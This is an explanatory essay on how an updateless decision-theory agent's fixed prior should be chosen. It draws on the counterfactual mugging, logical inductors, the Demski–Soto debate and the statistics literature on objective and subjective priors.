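# Choosing a Fixed Prior for an Agent That Evaluates Whole Policies

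## What an updateless agent does with its prior

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to hypotheses before it takes any observations into account. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an updating agent revises these probabilities as observations come in and acts on the latest ones. An updateless agent instead uses its prior to compare complete plans, each of which specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations. It picks the plan with the highest expected utility under the prior and follows that plan whatever it later observes.

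The idea of an updateless agent comes from online discussions of decision theory in 2009, where Wei Dai and others were looking for a way for an AI to make choices that avoided the known paradoxes. Statisticians had already argued for generations about how to choose a prior, with updating agents in mind. The two groups rarely cite each other, but they share much of the same mathematics, which shows where an updateless agent differs from an ordinary Bayesian.

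### Two coins and four policies

Suppose a drawer holds two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.2, and coin B with probability 0.8. Someone takes out one of them, flips it once and shows the result to an agent, who then guesses which coin it was. A correct guess has utility 1 and a wrong guess has utility 0, where utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome.

Let the prior be one half for each coin. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed result, so after heads the likelihoods are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, giving 0.1 and 0.4, and then rescales the products to add up to one. The posterior is therefore 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

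A policy specifies a guess for each result of the flip, so with two results and two possible guesses there are four policies. The table gives the chance that each policy produces a correct guess, first under the even prior and then under a prior that puts 0.9 on coin A.

| Policy | Even prior | Prior of 0.9 on A |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Always guess B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Guess B on heads, A on tails | 0.8 | 0.8 |
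| Guess A on heads, B on tails | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the even prior, the best policy is to guess B on heads and A on tails. An updating agent, which waits for the flip and then guesses the more likely coin, does the same. Under the lopsided prior, the best policy is to guess A after either result. The updating agent does this too, because even after heads, coin A has a posterior probability of 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

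Under the even prior, "A and heads" has probability 0.1, "B and heads" 0.4, "A and tails" 0.4 and "B and tails" 0.1. A policy's chance of guessing correctly is the sum of one heads probability and one tails probability. Its guess on heads doesn't affect which tails probability it can add, so the agent can choose the larger probability from each pair separately. Bayes's rule divides both probabilities in a pair by the same total, so the larger one stays larger and an agent that updates makes the same guesses.

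### Bayes risk and posterior expected loss

Statisticians call a policy a decision rule, and they usually count losses where decision theorists count utilities. Write θ for the state of the world, x for the observation, d(x) for the action that rule d prescribes after x, and L(θ, a) for the loss from action a in state θ. The risk of a rule in state θ is its average loss over the observations that θ could produce. Averaging the risk over the prior π gives the Bayes risk:

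r(d) = Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_x p(x|θ) L(θ, d(x))

A rule that makes this number as small as possible is a Bayes rule. Finding one looks like a large job, since the number of rules explodes as the possible observations multiply. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, gives a short proof that nobody has to search through them. Reversing the order of the sums gives

r(d) = Σ_x m(x) Σ_θ π(θ|x) L(θ, d(x))

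where m(x) is the total probability that the prior gives to observation x, and π(θ|x) is the posterior. The inner sum is the posterior expected loss. Each action d(x) turns up in one term of the outer sum and nowhere else, so a statistician who waits for x and minimises the posterior expected loss has found the action that a Bayes rule would have prescribed.

The result, as stated in Wellner's *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, requires that losses are never negative, that at least one rule has finite risk, and that a best action exists for almost every observation. The prior must also be a probability distribution, which excludes improper priors because their total weight is infinite. The result does not constrain what a rule prescribes after an observation to which the prior gives probability zero, since no choice there changes the rule's Bayes risk.

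Wellner's example resembles the one with two coins. One urn holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, a second holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green, and the statistician must say which urn a single ball came from. Mistaking the first urn for the second carries a loss of 10, and the opposite mistake a loss of 6. With three colours and two answers, there are eight possible rules. At even prior odds, the best rule is to choose the first urn only when the ball is green, which gives a Bayes risk of 2.1. If the prior probability of the first urn rises from 0.5 to just above 6/11, about 0.55, the best rule is to choose the first urn when the ball is blue as well. So even in the ordinary theory, a small shift in the prior can reverse an action.

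The loss function L(θ, a) depends on the state and the action taken, but not on what the rule would have prescribed after a different observation. This omission is harmless in most statistical problems, because objects such as urns and coins do not react to a statistician's plans.

### The counterfactual mugging

Other people do react to plans, and so would a machine that could predict an agent's choices. Vladimir Nesov posted a decision problem based on this fact to the forum LessWrong in March 2009. In a version with a smaller prize, a perfectly reliable predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the original prize as $10,000, with heads and tails swapped.

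The two relevant policies are paying on heads and refusing on heads. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450, and refusing has an expected value of $0. If the coin lands heads, an updating agent gives tails a posterior probability of zero. It then compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses no matter how large the prize on tails is.

The statisticians' proof fails because the payoff on tails now depends on the policy's instruction for heads, so that instruction appears in two terms of the outer sum instead of one. Choosing the best action for heads alone leaves out its effect on the tails term. Heads and tails are called branches, meaning ways things could have gone according to the prior, and a branch still counts in the sum after the agent knows that it did not happen.

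According to LessWrong, there is general agreement that an agent who can bind itself in advance to pay should do so, but people dispute whether a rational agent should pay if it first hears of the offer after the coin has landed. The argument for refusing is that this agent knows which branch it is in, and paying in that branch only loses money. In response, Chris Leong and another LessWrong user independently proposed a symmetric variant. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. A paying agent ends up $9,900 ahead on both heads and tails, while an updating agent only keeps its $100. The variant shows that ignoring the other branch can leave an agent worse off in every branch. It does not answer the original objection, because the agent who pays in Nesov's problem does end up poorer.

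Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent, so an updating agent that sees heads might wonder whether it is the simulated copy. If it gives that possibility enough weight, it can decide to pay without abandoning its posterior, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. The standard version of the problem assumes that the agent has no such suspicion.

### Updateless decision theory

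Five months after Nesov's problem, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described an agent that pays. The name updateless decision theory (UDT) came later, and an Alignment Forum entry credits Nesov as co-inventor. Dai's agent is a program whose designer gives it a list of other programs, which represent the worlds it cares about, and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. If what the agent wants in one world is independent of what happens in another, these preferences take the form of a probability distribution over worlds plus a utility for each. When the agent receives an input, it works out how each possible output would affect the worlds on its list and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

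An updateless agent never rules out worlds and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. Purely to save effort, it may leave a world out of its calculations if that world neither supplies the current input nor depends on the agent's output. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent is never asked for $100 in the tails world, but its payout there depends on what it would do if asked, so the tails world stays in the calculation.

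An updateless agent still learns from what it sees. In Dai's second example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw. A logarithmic score rewards accurate forecasts. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red among the balls left, as a Bayesian would. The agent never computes a posterior, but its forecasts follow the evidence because the best policy makes each forecast depend on the earlier draws.

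Dai's first version had a flaw, which he repaired in February 2010. It chose an output for each input separately, and that could leave the agent out of step with itself. LessWrong illustrates the trouble with an agent that sees a coin and then chooses between $10 and $20, but receives nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other side of the coin. Depending on its prior, the first version might settle on $10, out of an expectation that its counterpart would do so too. The repaired version chooses the whole policy at once and always takes the $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

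EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the worlds could run, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest total before any input arrives, and on receiving input X it returns f*(X).

Dai has since become less confident. In the post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed problems that the theory had raised or left open and said he was unsure whether it was on the right track.

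### Why the choice of prior matters more

Updating agents can often recover from a poor prior. Suppose two of them disagree about the coin from the drawer, one starting with 0.9 on A and the other with 0.9 on B. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of B by four, and each tail divides them by four. After ten flips with eight heads, both agents have multiplied those odds by 4,096, and even the one that initially favoured A now gives it a probability below 0.25%.

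A formula in Wellner's notes shows how fast this process is when a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. With a beta prior with parameters α and β, the estimate after n flips is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency of heads. The prior estimate has weight (α + β)/(α + β + n). Suppose two agents start with estimates of 0.2 and 0.8, and α + β is 10 for both. After they see the same 90 flips, their estimates differ by 0.06, and after 990 flips, by 0.006.

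This kind of agreement has limits. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the data, and data that do not bear on a question do not change opinions about it. Wellner describes a case with ten billion unknown quantities and far fewer observations, where the posterior for most of the unknowns is the same as the prior.

In the counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent with prior probability h of heads values the policy of paying at 1,000 − 1,100h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent with h = 0.5 pays, while an agent with h = 0.95 refuses because it values the policy at −$45. Both can see that the coin landed heads, and inspecting it further would not bring them any closer to agreement. Two updating agents with the same two priors would both refuse after seeing heads.

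Shared evidence can still make updateless agents' policies more alike if it arrives before the branches separate. If both agents had watched a thousand earlier flips of the same coin, and Omega's prediction had concerned an agent with that same history, their best policies could take those flips into account, just as Dai's forecaster takes account of the balls already drawn. Seeing heads is different because it separates the two branches, whose relative weight at that point stays as the prior fixed it.

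In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) extends the argument to a predictor that returns every week to ask for another $100, always citing the same coin flip. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would be collecting $10,000 a week. If the money matters equally each time, an updateless agent with an even prior on the coin pays on the hundredth visit for the same reason as on the first.

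Threats have the same structure, even without a perfect predictor. In an example from LessWrong, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only harms her, so an updating Alice lets it go. An updateless Alice carries it out if her prior gave Bob a low enough chance of stealing from someone who follows through. She accepts that harm even if her prior was wrong about Bob, because her policy already allowed for the theft.

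Updateless decision theory turns a prior into a policy, but it has no rule for choosing the prior. An updating agent needs only the beliefs it holds when it acts, whereas an updateless agent also needs a fixed prior for evaluating policies, which its designer has to supply. This need is easy to overlook in textbook problems because, as Demski observes, people who apply the theory to a puzzle generally assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the puzzle, so a coin described as fair gets one half. An agent in the real world has no such description to provide its prior.

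Accuracy is not a sufficient standard for choosing a prior. When Omega asks an agent to pay after the coin lands heads, the most accurate probabilities assign probability 1 to heads, and an agent that adopted them as its prior would refuse. Demski writes that asking which prior to use creates "a need for a normative standard on probability distributions beyond mere accuracy".

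## Deciding how much the prior should already know

The designer of an updateless agent knows many facts when choosing its prior, from arithmetic and physics to the results of particular coin flips. The designer can build a fact into the prior by giving it probability 1, or leave it for the agent to discover. An updating agent that discovers the fact reaches the same posterior either way. For an updateless agent, building the fact in removes the branch where it is false from the calculation, while discovering it later leaves that branch in place.

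An imaginary critic in Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* warns that an agent whose prior leaves too much open will sacrifice utility to worlds its designers don't believe in. The critic also warns that if the prior settles too much, the agent will turn down trades its designers would gladly have made in advance.

### Too much built-in information

In the counterfactual mugging with a $1,000 prize, an agent pays only if its prior gives tails, the branch with the reward, a probability above 1/11. A prior that already contains the result "heads" gives tails a probability of zero, so the agent refuses. Suppose the designer always builds in whichever result the coin gave. If the coin lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, when its prior would have contained heads. That agent would have refused, so Omega pays nothing. Before the flip, always building in the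 result has an expected value of $0, compared with $450 for an even prior.

If the designer has weaker information, the agent may still pay. Suppose the designer starts from even odds and hears from independent witnesses, each of whom reports the coin correctly three times in four. Each report of heads triples the odds in favour of heads. After two such reports the odds are 9 to 1, so t is 0.1 and the agent still pays, although the policy is worth only $10. A third raises the odds to 27 to 1, and the agent refuses.

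For a payment c and a prize P, paying is worth tP − c(1 − t), so the agent pays when t exceeds c/(c + P). The original prize of $10,000 lowers this threshold to 1/101, and the agent then keeps paying after four reports but not after five. An unreliable predictor raises the threshold. If Omega predicts correctly only 80% of the time, whatever the agent's policy, then paying raises the chance of the $1,000 prize on tails from 20% to 80%. The threshold is then 1/7, and the agent stops paying after the second report.

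### Facts that the predictor holds fixed

Some information is worth building into the prior even when it is evidence about the coin. The post *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, describes a mugging with smaller stakes. Omega generates a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1, and if it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2 if the agent would have paid on 0. The policy of paying is worth $0.50 on average. The agent can first look at a second bit, which matches Omega's bit 75% of the time.

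If the clue is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the clue is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent does better by refusing and getting nothing. The two clues are equally likely, so the policy of looking first is worth $0.625.

This gain depends on how Omega makes its prediction. When the bit is 1, Omega predicts what the agent would have done had the bit been 0, and the calculation assumes that the imagined agent saw the same clue as the real one. If Omega changed the clue to 0 as well, an agent that refuses after a clue of 0 would forfeit the prize. It would do better to decide before seeing the clue that it will pay.

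The same post gives a general proof. Suppose a predictor holds some fact fixed across all the branches it considers. An agent that doesn't know the fact must use the same policy whatever the fact is, while an agent that knows the fact can choose the best policy for each case. The informed agent can still choose the uninformed agent's policy, so the information never lowers its expected utility. Statisticians use this argument to show that free information cannot hurt an ordinary decision-maker, and the post applies it to policies instead of single actions.

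Whether the witnesses' reports belong in the prior therefore depends on Omega. If Omega asks what an agent with those same reports would have done, the designer loses nothing by including them, and refusing after the third report is the right policy. If Omega imagines an agent with different reports, including them can prevent a good trade. The designer needs to know which facts future predictors will hold fixed, which is hard to know in advance.

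Built-in knowledge also can't be measured on a single scale. With three facts, a designer has eight choices of which to settle and which to leave open, and some of these can't be ranked by how much knowledge they build in, such as settling only the coin and settling only the clue.

### Too little built-in information

A prior that left everything open would preserve every trade, including some very bad ones. Suppose the prior gives a one-in-a-million probability to a world where some being rewards the agent for giving up $100 in the actual world. By the threshold formula, the agent gives up the money if the reward exceeds about $100 million. Later evidence that no such being exists doesn't change this. Demski's example of an imaginary Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for refusing muggings on Earth, works the same way.

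A reader of Demski's earlier post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) compared the risks of the two errors. An AI whose prior leaves too much open could come under the control of entities that its designers don't think exist. If the prior settles too much, the AI could miss out on cooperation with distant agents that reason similarly. The reader preferred to follow human intuitions about which facts to leave open, and did not propose a formula.

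Very ignorant agents also have trouble working out a policy. If the prior leaves n yes-or-no facts open and the agent will learn all of them before making one yes-or-no choice, it has 2ⁿ situations to plan for and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible policies. That is 16 policies for two open facts, more than four billion for five, and a 309-digit number for ten. When predictors are involved, the agent can't count on being able to simplify the problem by treating each situation separately, as statisticians do. An agent that has set aside enough of what it knows may also be unable to state what it wants, since its preferences may refer to things like money or people that its prior no longer describes.

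Some participants in the online discussions describe choosing what to forget as choosing which more ignorant agent to trade with, since an agent that sets aside a fact lets one that doesn't know it make the decision. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees heads and its counterpart that sees tails can coordinate by both following the policy of an agent that has seen neither. This is an example of acausal trade, in which parties cooperate by reasoning about one another without any contact.

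An agent has to accept such a partner because of its general character, before learning what the partner recommends. Otherwise, the agent could choose to follow only the advice that suits its own branch. The partner must also know enough to produce a policy and still want roughly what the original agent wants. These conditions exclude the most ignorant candidates but leave many others.

### A mugging on a digit of pi

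Omega can run the same game using a digit of pi instead of a coin, choosing one far beyond any that the agent has calculated. An even digit counts as heads and an odd digit as tails. To show that the choice isn't rigged, Omega might have the agent name the digit's position before explaining the game. If the agent considers odd and even equally likely, it pays, just as it would with a fair coin.

Unlike a coin flip, the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the agent can discover it by calculation alone, and one of the two branches is mathematically impossible. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) calls this assumption unrealistic when, for example, someone offers bets on remote digits of pi. The assumption also determines how an updateless agent responds to the mugging. If the digit is even,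 a standard prior already gives that fact a probability of 1, so t is zero and the agent refuses.

A prior that leaves a digit of pi uncertain has to represent logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows. The designer then has to choose, for every mathematical fact, whether to build it into the prior or leave it uncertain. The first few digits of pi are common knowledge and the trillionth is not, but there is no obvious cutoff between them.

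### Using an early stage of a logical inductor

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and improves these probabilities over time. The statements include claims about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Programs trade the shares while a separate process lists theorems as it proves them. The prices must not allow any efficient trading program to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

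Suppose the market keeps pricing "even" at $0.70 for distant digits of pi, although only half of them turn out to be even. A program that kept selling at that price would earn an average of 20 cents a share, and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to move its prices for such digits towards $0.50 until it has enough computing power to calculate them. An early stage of the inductor can serve as a prior under which a distant digit is still uncertain, whereas a later stage will have computed it.

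In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski turned this into a procedure. An agent that will run its inductor to stage n selects a policy using the probabilities at a much earlier stage, f(n). The policy is a program that receives the probabilities at stage n and returns an action. The agent can still use its later calculations, but only in the way that looked best at stage f(n).

How slowly f grows determines which muggings the agent accepts. Suppose n is one million. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent selects its policy at stage 1,000, and if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, at about stage 20. Now suppose an inductor needs 500 stages to work out a certain digit, which is even. The square-root agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay, while the logarithm agent pays, provided its beliefs at stage 20 are sensible enough to value the trade correctly.

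That proviso matters because an early stage has poor beliefs about everything else too. Demski accepted this as a trade-off, saying that to pay in muggings on easier digits, "you have to accept crazier possibilities". A reader asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski answered that the initial stage's beliefs would be too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging or choose a sensible response.

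Two more of Demski's examples show how early the stage may need to be. In one, a predictor fills a large box with money if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum on the table. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can calculate whether the box is full. If the agent uses that knowledge to select its policy, it also takes the smaller sum whatever the predictor does, and a predictor that expects this leaves the box empty. The agent does better if it selects its policy early enough that the predictor can reproduce the selection and see that the agent will leave the smaller sum.

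In the other example, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function. The builder studies the code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it selects its policy before it knows whether it exists, it chooses to plant. But designers might well give an agent axioms about itself or data from its sensors at the start, and either would let it infer that it exists. If it knows this before selecting its policy, it has no reason to plant anything, even though its existence seems like a harmless fact to build into the prior.

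Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it depends on a careful choice of f but gives no guidance on how to choose it. A reader suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage should select the policy. Martín Soto replied that adding levels gives more protection from harmful information but leaves the first decision to an even sillier stage.

The procedure is also limited because f separates facts by how hard they are to calculate, which may not match the distinction between facts that predictors vary and facts they hold fixed. If the agent can't compare policies sensibly without a fact that is harder to calculate than Omega's digit, every stage is either too early to include that fact or too late to leave out the digit.

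The procedure is also only partly updateless. As n grows, f(n) grows with it, so the early stage eventually learns any particular digit. This rules out some repairs. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll destroys a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as a random experiment. Demski sketched a proof, which one reader doubted, that the agent would eventually decide never to cross. Any f that keeps growing would reach the stage where the agent finds this argument.

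### Whether the impossible branch makes sense

Another way to get an ignorant prior might be to withhold the theorems from the inductor. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes such an agent. The design fails because it treats uncertainty about which logical theory is correct as uncertainty about the results of computations. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of its two obstacles.

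*Doubts about Updatelessness* explains that an advanced inductor that has seen enough of pi's initial digits gives high probability to the true value of a distant digit that it has not been shown, because some of its trading programs calculate pi. In the post's version of the mugging, where the agent pays $1 on 0 and can receive $2 on 1, such an agent refuses to pay if the true digit is 0. If the true digit is 1, it adopts the policy of paying on 0, since it is almost certain that it will never have to. If this fools Omega, someone who gives the digit even odds would value this agent at $1.00 and an agent that always pays at $0.50.

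One objection is that in a world where the digit was 0, the agent's calculation would also have given 0, and the agent would have refused. According to the post, nobody can define such a world cleanly. An inductor's trading programs calculate pi in many ways, including encrypted calculations, random simulations and methods no mathematician has invented. To make all of them return a false digit, Omega would have to alter the rest of mathematics too. If it alters only the calculations it recognises, two agents with the same beliefs can receive different rewards because one hides its calculations better.

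The post concludes that these problems have more to do with influencing a predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds. This weakens the case for leaving digits uncertain as a general principle. But the practical problem remains, because a predictor can still reward agents based on an imperfect simulation of them, and a designer still has to decide which calculations the agent should make before it chooses a policy.

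### Soto's trade-off

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that an agent cannot have both the full value of learning a fact and the full strategic value of not acting on it. Knowing the digit of pi helps whenever the agent needs the right answer, but acting on it in the mugging breaks the coordination between the agent and its counterpart in the other branch. The agent might try to learn everything and then decide which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, the coordination is already lost, and if it doesn't, the agent is following a policy chosen from its prior.

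Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on related decision theories, objected that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant. It can learn any fact and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Suppose it expects to meet either Omega or a quiz host who asks for the digit. It can adopt a policy of calculating the digit for the host and paying Omega regardless of the digit, which gives it the full value of both encounters.

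Soto agreed and traced the problem to the choice of policy. The agent must decide in advance which actions will depend on which facts, and it can only judge this from its prior. The policy for Omega and the quiz host works because the agent foresees both encounters. A real agent has not thought of most of the situations it will face, so it needs to learn more before it can write a good policy. In doing so, it may learn something it should have left open. This is especially hard to avoid with mathematical facts, because the agent has to calculate just to compare policies. Agents with different priors will also make different choices and may then fail to coordinate.

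Another participant in the discussion proposed building the results of all the agent's calculations into the prior and leaving only its observations uncertain. An agent with such a prior never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays in a mugging that depends on a coin, but it refuses in one that depends on a digit once it has calculated that the digit is the wrong one. The participant accepted that loss because such muggings seemed unlikely to be common. Soto doubted that there is a sharp boundary between calculation and observation, and worried more that other agents would go on exploiting agents that act on what they calculate. The boundary problem seems less serious for a machine, whose designer can specify an input channel and treat everything that arrives through it as an observation. The risk of exploitation depends on what other agents are like, which the rule does not determine.

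Demski responded to the trade-off by accepting muggings some of the time, to "have some cake and eat some too". *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* illustrates this with a calculation for the repeated mugging on a single coin flip, keeping the $10,000 prize but limiting the mugger to five visits and starting the agent with $500. Demski treats the two branches as parties to a bargain and applies John Nash's bargaining rule, which here selects the policy with the largest product of the branches' final wealth.

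| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the rewarded branch | Wealth in the paying branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The rule recommends paying twice. This protects the poorer branch but does much worse by the usual standard. Under an even prior, the agent ends with an average of $10,400 if it pays twice and $25,250 if it pays every time. The recommendation also changes to paying on all five visits if the agent starts with $1,000 instead of $500. Demski offered the calculation only as a toy example, and acknowledged that the paying branch has no reason to accept the bargain unless it gets something in return elsewhere.

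Soto was not persuaded that a mixture escapes the trade-off. An agent can act on what it has learned in some muggings and ignore it in others, but each decision still goes one way or the other. Similarly, someone with five cakes can eat some and keep the rest, but cannot both eat and keep any one of them. The two positions are compatible, because Demski's mixture captures part of each benefit over a series of decisions, while Soto claims that no procedure captures all of both.

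Soto and Demski had also tried to reconcile the two benefits by using logical inductors to build mathematical learning into an agent. According to Soto, the attempt only made the trade-off look more fundamental and left "what exactly to update on" as a free parameter. Soto doesn't expect a general theorem to set this parameter, and suggests studying the priors humans actually have and the environment they live in. Soto considers part of this study close to ethics, because people would have to decide which possible worlds they care about and which they are willing to give up.

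## Deciding whose prior it is: personal belief, logic or convention

Soto suggests studying the priors that humans have, which assumes that a prior gets its authority from people's opinions. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1930s. Subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hold that a prior represents some person's beliefs. According to the logical view, a body of evidence fixes one correct probability for each claim, whatever anyone believes. According to the conventional view, a community can adopt a prior by agreement, much as it adopts a unit of measurement.

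### Jeffreys's change of mind

The British scientist Harold Jeffreys started with the logical view and moved towards the conventional one, as Kass and Wasserman document in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996). In 1931, Jeffreys wrote that a proposition has only one probability on given data and that anyone who assigns a different one is "simply wrong", as if they had made a mistake in logic. Savage later labelled this position "necessarist". Jeffreys gave finitely many hypotheses equal probabilities unless there was a definite reason to favour one. A subjectivist agrees that unequal probabilities express more confidence in one hypothesis, but doesn't require a reason for it.

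By 1955, Jeffreys accepted that many ways of choosing a prior might turn out equally good, in which case scientists could pick one "by international agreement", as they do with units. When Savage complained that nobody had managed to define what it means to "know nothing", Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?" Jeffreys still looked for the best rule for each kind of problem, and the formula that now bears his name was one of these rules, but he no longer claimed that only one prior was logically permissible.

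None of these writers had updateless agents in mind, but the designer of such an agent has a different job under each view. If the logical view is right, the designer has to work out the correct probabilities. These depend on the evidence, so the designer must still decide which evidence to include.

If priors are conventions, the designer needs an agreement on which one to use. The comparison with units is weak, because an engineer who switches from feet to metres can still build the same bridge, but a different prior can change whether an updateless agent pays Omega. Still, Soto warned that agents with different priors may fail to coordinate, and a shared convention would remove that obstacle.

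### The exchange between Berger and Goldstein

According to Kass and Wasserman, most Bayesians in the 1990s accepted subjectivism in principle, but most of their analyses used priors produced by formal rules. In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a debate in which James Berger argued for formal rules and Michael Goldstein argued for personal judgement.

In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger distinguished four meanings of "objective". The most ambitious is a completely coherent objective method for learning from data, which Berger considered unattainable. A more modest aim, which Berger thought statisticians could often achieve, is to find the best way to express the uncertainty in one well-defined scenario, such as estimating a correlation. Where they can't, as in most hypothesis tests, they can at least agree on a convention. Few experienced Bayesians dispute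 the weakest claim, that objective methods are a collection of ad hoc but useful tools.

Berger's second aim doesn't transfer easily to an updateless agent. Berger accepted that the recommended prior can depend on the question, even when the statistical model stays the same. For a normal distribution, the prior recommended for estimating the mean differs from the one for estimating the mean divided by the standard deviation. An updateless agent can't switch priors between questions, because it compares whole policies that cover all of them. The agent would need either the general method that Berger thought unattainable or a convention.

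Goldstein argued in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* that a default prior can throw away what people know. In one example, Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and she gets nine cups out of ten right. Harry says he can predict fair coin flips by extrasensory perception, and he also gets nine out of ten right. Goldstein was fairly convinced by Joan but not by Harry, although the data are the same. If a genuine ability means being right 90% of the time, nine successes in ten tries are about 40 times as likely from ability as from guessing. Someone who started with even odds that Joan has the ability should raise the probability to about 0.975, while someone who gave Harry one chance in a million should raise it only to about one in 25,000.

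Goldstein stopped using this example in teaching after finding that some students considered Harry's powers perfectly plausible. When priors differ in this way, Goldstein advises computing the result for every prior that informed people might reasonably hold, and treating a claim as proven only if all of them lead to it. Designers could test policies in the same way. In the mugging with a $1,000 prize, they don't need to agree on the probability of tails as long as they all put it above 1/11.

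Several commentators sided with Goldstein, including Fienberg, whose *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?* described a "fruitless search for the objective prior". But Kass, in *Kinds of Bayesians* (2006), thought that Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from any given dataset. Updateless agents with different priors can't always rely on data to bring them to similar conclusions.

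### Asking the builders for their prior

The imaginary critic in Demski's essay, a subjectivist, says the builders should use "exactly our own prior" to avoid building in too little or too much knowledge. The agent would then give something up in one branch only when the builders themselves would have considered the gain in another branch worth it.

The critic also cites work by Ben Levinstein showing that an agent tends to rate its own beliefs highest when it rates beliefs by how useful they will be for its later decisions. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. For example, Alice can consistently think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more information, even though she doesn't know what his beliefs are.

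Demski's main objection is that the builders don't know their own prior. Statisticians usually learn someone's prior by asking, which is called elicitation. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) describes a facilitator who draws out an expert's knowledge and an analyst who turns the answers into a probability distribution. The most direct method is to ask for probabilities, but the wording of a question can distort the answer. For example, if a question mentions a number, the expert's estimate may stay too close to it.

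Elicitation can work well on a limited problem. Goldstein's group worked with the telecoms company BT to express software testers' beliefs about likely faults as probabilities. The group then used those probabilities to design eight tests that were together more efficient than the original team's 233.

Berger had a less encouraging experience with a larger problem, a study of fuel economy with roughly 3,000 parameters. Some parameters had effectively no data, so Berger's team questioned statistically trained engineers. The work was expensive and required extensive training. The engineers were initially far too confident, their distributions almost never overlapped, and some were confused about what a positive correlation meant. The team still used default priors for the vast majority of the parameters.

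Berger also pointed out that a complete prior usually requires infinitely many exact numbers, while an expert can supply only a few rough ones. The statistician fills in the rest, often with whatever is convenient. The prior also depends on how the expert is questioned, since a scientist asked about a quantity directly will almost certainly end up with a different prior from one asked to predict data. De Finetti's version of subjectivism lets people state only the expectations they feel able to give. But an updateless agent has to compare policies across all the branches, so someone has to supply the expectations that were left out.

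Elicitation has not become routine even in statistics. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) attributes this to a lack of practical tools and convincing success stories. Testing a new method is also hard, because many highly qualified people must carry out complex tasks with unfamiliar software. The prior of a general-purpose agent would have to cover far more than fuel economy, and its builders might disagree as much as Berger's engineers did.

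In a reply to the commentators, Goldstein objected to treating priors as data to collect from experts. Goldstein compared elicitation to building a scientific model, which takes several rounds of criticism and justification. If that is right, the agent's builders may not have a finished prior to report.

### Two candidate human priors

The critic in Demski's essay then proposes that the AI should study humans and estimate their prior. Suppose the builders have narrowed the candidates to two, P1 and P2. They can't tell which one represents their beliefs, but a superintelligent AI could. Suppose also that P2 is so bad that an updateless agent giving each candidate a weight of one half would cause a catastrophe, as judged by P1. The critic agrees that this agent should learn which candidate is right and discard the other. Demski responds that the builders are in the same position as the AI,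 because they too are still learning which prior to use.

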